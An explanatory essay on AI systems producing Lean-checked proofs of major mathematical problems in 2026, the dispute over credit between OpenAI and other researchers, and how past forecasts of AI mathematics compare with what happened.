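The theorem's name comes first, then a colon, then the statement, 2 = 2. The proof follows the word `by`. Here it is only `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of any proof, so a finished project that contains `sorry` has a gap in its proof. Replacing it with `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", gives a real proof. `rfl` works when both sides are the same once Lean has calculated them. If the statement is changed to 2 = 3, Lean reports an error for `rfl`.

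A slightly longer example uses an assumption:

```
theorem swap_sides (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  rw [h]
```

The first line introduces two natural numbers, a and b, and an assumption, h, that a = b. The goal is to show that b = a. `rw [h]` uses h to rewrite a as b, which turns the goal into b = b, and Lean closes that by reflexivity. Without the assumption, the rewriting step fails, however obvious the conclusion looks. A research proof works the same way but has far more steps, all of which are checked by a small program called the *kernel*. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

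Lean users share a library called Mathlib, which Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. Writing formal proofs by hand is very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days and 13 million lines. The mathematics wasn't new. As the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, the AI followed a 1995 account of the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had found. The project showed that AI could turn a very long human proof into Lean within days.

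Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In a later post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. But the code allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although no proof of it will pass. Errors that turn a hard statement into an easy one are more dangerous. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, which can be a lot of work. The Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

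### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. The Millennium problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed at some point can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a *blow-up*. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, checked in Lean, that blow-up can happen. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how OpenAI's agents found the proof and how much they drew on the work of two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

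Clay's version of the problem allows an outside force to stir the fluid, as a propeller would, as long as the force varies smoothly. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had built blow-ups in related equations out of infinitely many layers. As Tao (2026), a Fields medallist who has followed AI mathematics closely, explains, they start with a well-behaved flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, and then they add a smaller and faster ripple on top. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the total force in their construction was rough, which Clay's rules don't allow. The remaining step was to build the layers so that the total force stays smooth.

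About 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, found such a cascade in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about a century. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the agents working on this problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, which fits Willison's estimate of about $6.5 million for 130 billion tokens at public prices.

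The agents found the last step in under four days, using a general strategy they didn't invent. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked on that approach for years without finding the step, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

The Lean check covers the theorem but not necessarily OpenAI's written explanation of it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI asked to translate a proof into Lean may prove the same theorem in a different way. The theorem is proved either way, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the written version still has to check it by hand.

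### The dispute over credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released blow-up proofs for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The pair had worked for almost a year with models from several companies, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for Euler.

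Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI started its project only after hearing of the pair's progress, and that it used the same method. The two had been putting all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. By Buckmaster's account, the company said the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer the question about training.

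OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted it to start its project on 1 September, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. It says it offered a joint announcement, and it recognises that the pair solved the Euler problem first. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied using the pair's prompts or proofs and said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs.

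That similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams were extending the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI could help settle the question by disclosing what its model trained on. If the model had learned from the drafts, the agents would have found less for themselves than the 88 hours suggest, but this would not affect whether the proof is correct. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster, despite the quarrel, compared what AI had done to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov.

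### The October release and Yang–Mills

OpenAI followed one very expensive proof with hundreds of cheap ones, published on 6 October in 722 papers from many branches of mathematics. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result. Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes, whose coverage Torres summarises, counts 377 results and writes that most came from a single prompt. The counts differ, perhaps because one result can fill more than one paper.

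Some of the papers have been checked more thoroughly than others. About 290 came with Lean code, according to Xena, but in around 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never said otherwise. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Other papers concern the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Hong Wang won a 2026 Fields Medal largely for proving the standard three-dimensional case, and OpenAI's papers address two other cases.

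Despite these gaps, the release showed that AI could produce research in bulk. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof wrote that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems", both in Lean and in ordinary mathematical writing. They were much more worried about people rushing to formalise everything with it.

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of another Millennium problem. Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI proved that the quantum version of the theory makes mathematical sense in four-dimensional spacetime. Physicists had used it successfully for decades without such a proof. The other half of the problem, showing that the theory's lightest particle must have a mass above zero, remained open in late November. *Proof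 by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), by a committee of five outside experts, accepts the proof but objects that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*. For numbers s greater than 1, its value is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

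and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. (A complex number has two parts, called real and imaginary, and corresponds to a point on a plane.) The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all of its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line.

This matters because the positions of the zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers occur. If all the zeros lie on the line, the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is off by at most about √x × log x ÷ 25, for all but small x. For the roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million.

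On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude. It also covers the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of similar functions. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. There was no paper to read, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

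Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. By his account, he and Claude had worked together for months, and he chose the starting point, combining two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting. Near the end, Claude got well ahead of him. It made dozens of suggestions that astonished him, including one to repeat a standard operation, the theta lift, about √X times to study primes up to X.

In outline, the proof puts upper and lower bounds on one enormous quantity. Both bounds contain the same main term, which cancels, so nobody has to calculate it. The remaining terms limit how far the number of primes can differ from the expected number, tightly enough to force the zeros onto the line.

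The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks, which correspond to questions that Buzzard had posted on 12 November:

- **The statement is right.** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the work of putting it there, so the wording was not Alpöge's or Claude's.
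- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it on their own machines and got the same output.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines with the one in Mathlib, in case some definition had changed along the way.
- **The proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

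The last check was reasonable because Lean's developers had recently found a bug in its kernel that could have let a false proof through. A false proof would pass all of these checkers only if a different flaw in each one let it through.

A long proof that nobody had formalised was harder for people to check. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, an expert had been reading the draft for months, and within about eight hours of its posting several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

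Mathematicians do not yet fully understand the Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the three results of 20 November by how well people have understood them, with Riemann last. The best understood is a readable, Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without outside force, which would be stronger than OpenAI's September theorem, but that proof is still incomplete.

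Understanding the Riemann proof may take less time than its length suggests. On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a version of 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) reports that by 1 December Thorne was lecturing on it to a packed hall in Cambridge. The next day Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that the main theorems were checked by computer.

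### Why progress was so fast

Developers can train a model on mathematics without paying a person to judge each answer. In its simplest form, the training works like this:

1. The model attempts the same problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs each proof through Lean.
3. The developers' software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that reasoning like that of the successful attempts becomes more likely.
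4. The process repeats with other problems, and with harder ones as the model improves.

No program like Lean exists for judging whether a business plan is wise or a novel is good. People have to do it, which is slow, and they disagree. Checking only the final answer to a math problem rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument. Lean avoids this by checking the whole argument.

This training also makes longer reasoning useful. A model that has learned to test its own steps and abandon a bad approach can use an extra hour well, whereas an ordinary language model mostly follows the first approach it generates. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 on the school examination came largely from this change.

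Running many agents helps for a related reason. Suppose that one attempt has a probability p of solving a problem. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 10,000 have a chance of more than 99.99%. These figures are too high for real attempts, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. OpenAI's agents also exchanged messages and could build on one another's partial results. But thousands of attempts are of little use unless someone can find the successful one. Reading 10,000 long proofs would take specialists years, whereas Lean can reject the bad ones automatically.

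Mathematics has practical advantages too. An agent doesn't need a laboratory, customers or permission to try an idea, and it can begin the next attempt as soon as one fails. Mathlib gives it a large stock of reliable results to build on, and the published literature contains strategies, such as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's, that people may not have had time to pursue fully. Few other kinds of work have all these advantages, which is one reason researchers disagree about how far success in mathematics will carry over to other fields.

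### What the record leaves out

Companies announce the proofs their models find, but seldom the failed attempts. In its September project, OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. According to Willison, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, so roughly 170 billion went on problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced no other Millennium solution at the time. It also did not disclose how many problems its models tried to get the 722 papers in its October release, so nobody outside the company can work out a success rate. If the models tried 1,000 problems, they solved most of them, but if they tried 50,000, they failed at nearly all, and the figure of three hours per result leaves out most of the computing.

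A company can also look stronger than it is by picking its successes from the huge number of open questions in mathematics, some of which are open only because few people have tried them. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wrote that before November one could reasonably ask whether AI was picking off the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis is much harder to dismiss in this way, because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035, according to the same post. The objection still applies to the October papers.

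The amount of human steering is the hardest thing to judge from outside. It ranged from a single prompt, for most of the October results, to months of work by an expert who had prepared for the Riemann hypothesis since his student days. OpenAI named only itself as author, so outsiders cannot tell what its own mathematicians did, such as whether they reworded a prompt after a failure or discarded papers that looked wrong. Anthropic's August paper gives more detail, in an appendix on how the discovery came about. So far, only Alpöge's brief account describes how the Riemann proof was found. It would be useful to give the same model the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge's starting idea, and to publish the outcome whether or not it succeeded.

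## Forecasts of expert-level mathematics, checked against what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but most of the many dated predictions about AI in mathematics can now be graded. The best-known early one was far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They had some reason to think so, since their program, the Logic Theorist, had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the logical foundations of mathematics. But those theorems were already known. The earliest plausible success with a new one came only in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s, and it is debatable whether that theorem counts as important.

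Forecasts made since 2016 have mostly erred in the other direction. The table includes forecasts about the Putnam, a very hard competition for North American undergraduates, and MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school competitions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict future scores on MATH. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky each gave odds that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Superforecasters and subject experts answered a similar question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022.

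| Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer proves an important new theorem by 1968 | 1996 at the earliest |
| AI researchers, 2016 survey | AI matches the best Putnam contestants in 2050 | 2025 |
| AI researchers, 2016 survey | AI routinely proves theorems fit for top journals in 2059 | Partly met in 2026 |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 |
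| Yudkowsky, 2021 | At least a 16% chance of IMO gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Christiano, 2022 | An 8% chance of IMO gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | A 2.3% chance of IMO gold by 2025; median date 2035 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | An 8.6% chance of IMO gold by 2025; median date 2030 | Gold in July 2025 |
| AI researchers, ESPAI 2023 | Theorems fit for top journals in 2045; a famous open problem in 2050 | Partly met in 2026; September 2026 |
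| Richard Borcherds, 2024 | AI overtakes people at mathematical research in about 2034 | Undecided |
| AI researchers, ESPAI 2024 | A famous open problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI Digest's participants, around the start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Daniel Litt, March 2025 | Three-to-one odds against AI writing a top-journal paper on its own by 2030 | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
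| LEAP's experts, 2025 | AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem: 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

### Forecasts about competition problems

When Steinhardt's forecasters made their predictions, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH. They expected the score to almost double within a year and to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. Google's model Minerva reached 50.3% at the end of June 2022, three years earlier than they had forecast.

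Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, and chose the IMO as a test. Yudkowsky thought an AI gold medal was at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so the gold-medal results in 2025 should at least double a reader's odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view. A reader who began at 50–50 would move to about 67–33. This is a real change but hardly settles the argument, since both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Christiano also correctly doubted that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, giving it a 4% chance. The gold-standard models in 2025 solved every problem except the last.

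In the 2022 tournament, the experts' probability that AI would win gold at the IMO was almost four times the superforecasters'. The two groups were about equally accurate on short-range questions overall, so knowledge of the subject seems to have helped more on mathematics than on the other questions.

The oldest survey forecasts were the furthest off. In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents expected AI to take 34 years to match the best Putnam contestants. By late 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected this within ten years. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student scored 90.

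### The 2054 forecast

ESPAI's most ambitious mathematics question, introduced in 2023, was when AI could solve one of a given list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, "without more input from humans". The combined forecast was 27 years, or 2050. A fourth round followed in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd gives that round's median date for solving such a problem as about 2054.

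The date therefore seems to have moved four years later between the two surveys. During that time, Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the IMO and OpenAI released o1. The two figures may summarise the answers in different ways, so the four years shouldn't be taken literally. But there is no sign that the year's results in mathematics made researchers expect a famous problem to be solved sooner.

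OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Measured from the survey, the comparison is:

- expected wait: December 2024 to 2054, or about 29 years (348 months)
- actual wait: December 2024 to September 2026, or 21 months
- 348 ÷ 21 ≈ 17 times sooner than the median

Someone who gives an event even odds by 2054 still gives it some chance of happening early. If the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance within 29 years implies 2.4% a year. On that assumption, the respondents gave about a 4% chance to the event happening within 21 months, as it did.

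The survey's definition makes the forecast error slightly larger. It counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could make AI do it "in less than a year if they chose to". OpenAI completed the task in September 2026, so with hindsight it was already feasible around September 2025, only nine months after the survey. The result also fits the rest of the question's wording unusually well. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, a set much like the list in the question, and the agents worked without further mathematical help, though they relied on a published strategy.

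The outcome is less clear for ESPAI's other research question, which asked when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, *including generating the theorems to prove*. Respondents to the 2016 survey said 2059, and respondents to the 2023 survey said 2045. The forecast changed by an average of only about a month between 2022 and 2023, although the sample was small enough that the true change could have been up to seven years in either direction. AI now proves such theorems in bulk, but most of its famous results answer questions that people had posed, so a strict judge could say that it has met only half of this milestone.

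### LEAP's experts and the prediction sites

In 2025, LEAP's panellists answered an easier question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" somebody else in solving one. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower.

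These percentages also imply that a first success would become easier with time. A rise from zero in mid-2025 to 20% at the end of 2030 works out to a chance of about 4% a year. A rise from 20% to 60% over the next ten years cuts the chance of no success from 80% to 40%, which works out to about 7% a year for as long as no problem has been solved.

Under the squared-error rule, an expert who said 10% for 2027 gets a penalty of (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. Someone who knew nothing about mathematics or AI and answered 50% would get 0.25. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, answered 7% and gets 0.86.

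The experts also underestimated how quickly AI would progress on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

People on prediction sites gave higher probabilities, though few bet heavily. In July 2025 a small play-money market, Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, put the chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029 at 55%. On Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38% in November 2025, with 230 forecasters. But in June 2026, a month after AI had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the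 strict rules require the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

A few individuals expected success this early. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called that forecast "pure fantasy". In February 2025 the writer L Rudolf L published a scenario in which Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026 by using enormous computing power to search for proofs. He got the company wrong but was close on the timing and the method.

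### Daniel Litt's bet

Litt, a number theorist and geometer at the University of Toronto, had been testing AI models on mathematics for years. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) describes him as a sceptic who pushed back against hype. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, the bet began in March 2025, when Litt mocked exaggerated predictions about AI on social media and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize replied by proposing a wager.

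The full terms appear in a prediction market that Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, opened on the result:

- By March 2030, AI can produce papers in number theory as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, published in 2025.
- It works autonomously, with no detailed guidance about the mathematics.
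- It spends at most $100,000 on computing per paper.
- Litt himself judges the quality.

Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750, so the bet made sense for Besiroglu if he put the chance above 25%, and for Litt if he put it below. Litt thought AI would probably be involved in such a paper by 2030 but was quite unlikely to write one alone.

By February 2026 Litt expected to lose. In April, traders in Besiroglu's market put the chance at 63%. Litt conceded in early August, less than 18 months into the five-year bet, after OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. OpenAI said nobody had made progress on the main question in these problems for at least a decade. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős's problems, called three of the results "big news" but rejected talk of replacing mathematicians, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026).

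Cost was no longer an obstacle either. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost of each solution below $2,000, but did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. This hardly matters for the bet, because its $100,000 budget covers 50 attempts at $2,000 each. AI could fail on 49 problems and still produce a paper within the limit.

Litt had not technically lost the bet yet. He told Be Giant that AI still had not met the terms, but that he expected it to very soon. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in number theory and far above any journal's usual standard, but it would not have decided the bet because Levent Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months.

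Litt had mistakenly assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the high-quality work that models do is "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He had also reasoned that models already knew far more than any person, and that a human with that much knowledge would certainly be doing excellent mathematics. Since the models weren't, he concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. They acquired some of those abilities more easily than he expected, and didn't need others because their superhuman strengths made up for the lack. Litt had already described this unevenness in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*.

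### Three Fields medallists

In 2024 Epoch AI interviewed three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, about when AI might automate their work. All three thought it possible in principle. Richard Borcherds guessed it would take "about ten years or so" for AI to overtake people at research. Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. Timothy Gowers named no date but expected AI to take people out of the process eventually.

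When an AI system came close to gold in 2024 at the IMO, a competition for school students, Gowers called the result "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Less than two years later, in May 2026, he said he would not hesitate to recommend OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture to the *Annals*, a leading mathematics journal, according to MINT Research.

Tao's forecast runs until 2027 or 2028. It already looks wrong about solving problems, since OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes without a mathematician directing them, but it may still turn out right about research as a whole, which includes deciding what is worth proving. Tao had expected people and AI to gain a lot of experience working together first, and Alpöge's months of work with Claude were an example. Borcherds also expected such a phase, but thought it would be short.

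In the interviews, Tao also gave a good explanation of why AI was weak at research in 2024. He said models were bad at learning from a failed approach, and had few examples to learn from because mathematicians publish their best proofs but not their mistakes. The interviewees suggested recording people at work, or producing examples with proof-checking programs. Epoch AI added a possibility that none of them had raised, reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of reasoning, as OpenAI had used for o1. The mathematicians were right about the weakness but didn't foresee how quickly this kind of training would reduce it.

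### Did forecasters extend the wrong line?

In an October 2026 review of his own errors, Todd blames some of them on how he read benchmark scores. He had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%, when a rise from 10% to 20% is closer. He also says he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

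FrontierMath shows how much the choice of line matters. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025. On a straight line, another nine months at 39 points a year gives 41 + 0.75 × 39 ≈ 70%. The other natural choice is to extend the *odds*, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved:

1. At 2%, the odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204.
2. At 41%, they are 0.41 ÷ 0.59 = 0.695, which is 34 times higher.
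3. If the odds multiply by 34 in a year, they multiply by 34^0.75 ≈ 14.1 in nine months.
4. That gives odds of 0.695 × 14.1 ≈ 9.8, or a score of 9.8 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 91%.

Plotting the logarithm of the odds turns this into a straight line, so forecasters call it a log-odds trend. Its advantage is that a predicted score can never pass 100%. Todd gives the actual score in September 2026 as 94%, so the log-odds line was off by 3 points and the ordinary line by 24.

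This success depends heavily on the starting point, and the test has changed. The first scores came from 180 problems. Epoch AI later expanded the set to 290 and by September 2026 had revised at least the hardest tier. Correcting faulty problems could raise scores slightly, but it can't explain a jump of more than 50 points. The early scores of OpenAI's o3 are a larger problem. It scored 24% in December 2024, only weeks after the best score was 2%, but Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the released version on the larger set in April 2025.

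| Starting score | Straight line to September 2026 | Log-odds line to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, late 2024 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, December 2024 | 54% | 56% |
| 10%, April 2025 | 76% | 85% |

On FrontierMath, the log-odds line is more accurate from every starting point, but every line falls short of 94%. A forecaster who began from o3's announced score would have expected about 56% and been badly wrong with either method.

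Forecasters can also do well over one year without any formula. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, people who answered AI Digest's survey before o3's result did not foresee the jump, and o3 had passed their median forecast for the end of 2025 by the end of 2024. Those who answered afterwards forecast much higher scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* confirms that the published median of 40% was almost exactly right.

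### The gap between known answers and new ideas

Todd offers a better explanation for errors like the 2054 forecast than a poor choice of line, because no benchmark score can be converted into a date for solving a Millennium problem. He thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insight. Simon and Newell made the opposite mistake in 1958, when their program could prove known theorems and they expected new ones to follow soon.

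In 2026 the gap between saturating the hardest benchmark and solving open problems was close to zero. Models began solving open problems from Epoch AI's list and disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture before they had saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier. They then saturated that tier and solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same month. Either the new results needed less insight than people had supposed, or training on problems with known answers also produces insight. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the first explanation fairly well, since the agents completed a strategy that two mathematicians had already developed. The unit-distance result fits it less well, because Erdős and most people after him had expected the opposite answer.

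Litt made a related but more general mistake. He compared models with human mathematicians, who usually have knowledge, judgement and persistence together, and assumed that a weakness in one of these would limit what the models could do overall. It would be a mistake to draw the same inference from Tao's remark about failed approaches, because an agent that learns little from a failure can still succeed if ten thousand others are trying something else and a computer can recognise the correct proof.

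These two explanations account for most of the error in forecasts of research mathematics, but they have different implications for AGI. If new insights are easier to produce than people think, other sciences may progress quickly too. If models succeed by substituting broad knowledge and many attempts for human skills, they will do best where results are easy to check, which is not the case in much of the economy.

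### Were the questions at fault?

Vague wording is a weaker explanation. "Important", "substantially assist" and "without more input" are all open to interpretation, and people who imagined a stricter test would have given later dates. But LEAP's question set one of the loosest tests, and its experts still gave it only a 20% chance of being met by 2030.

A forecast's wording affects when it can be judged to have failed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer she judged that this had clearly failed, but *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review on her blog Planned Obsolescence, concedes that the result was more ambiguous than she had assumed. Leading journals can take a year or more to referee a paper, so even if AI wrote one worthy of the *Annals* in May, the journal might not accept it by December. The Metaculus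 question that requires publication has the same delay. Testing forecasts only by such rules means recording AI's achievements late, which makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

### What the error implies for AGI dates

Even if researchers were wrong by a factor of 17 about a famous open problem, one surprise in one field is a poor basis for adjusting AGI forecasts, because the result depends almost entirely on the factor chosen. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median AGI date of 2050, a wait of 24 years. Dividing that wait by 17 would bring AGI to late 2027. If AGI instead took two-thirds of the expected time, it would arrive in 2042.

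The table may also seem to contain more evidence than it does. Most of the forecasts that failed after 2021 failed because training on problems with checkable answers worked far better than people expected. The four failed IMO forecasts therefore amount to roughly one surprise.

If forecasters underestimate AI in general, their dates should be too late by similar amounts in every field. If mathematics was unusually easy to train for, the errors should be large in mathematics and programming, and smaller or absent elsewhere. Todd's review mostly supports the second explanation. AI reached the scores he forecast in mathematics and competitive programming years early. Most forecasters only modestly underestimated the share of work tasks AI would assist with by the end of 2025, expecting 4% when the figure was 5.7%. Most, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large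 effects on GDP or employment.

The general hypothesis could still be right, though, because the smaller errors were also mostly underestimates. Even *AI 2027*, which most readers considered extreme, forecast annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Customers paid even without a proof checker to verify the results. Among the groups that Todd scored, company leaders were almost the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

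Respondents to the 2016 survey made errors in both directions. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within 5.6 years, or by early 2022, but no robot could do this by then. They expected AI to succeed at the Putnam competition, one of the hardest mathematics contests in the world, 28 years after that, around 2050, which was about 24 years too pessimistic. A general tendency to underestimate AI can't explain both errors. Respondents got the order wrong, probably because they ranked tasks by how hard people find them.

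Respondents to the 2023 survey made a similar mistake. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, three years before their date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. They evidently thought that solving such a problem was about as hard as doing everything else people do. AI has now solved one, but machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people. Bringing the HLMI date forward by as much as the mathematics date would therefore repeat the assumption that the two are about equally hard.

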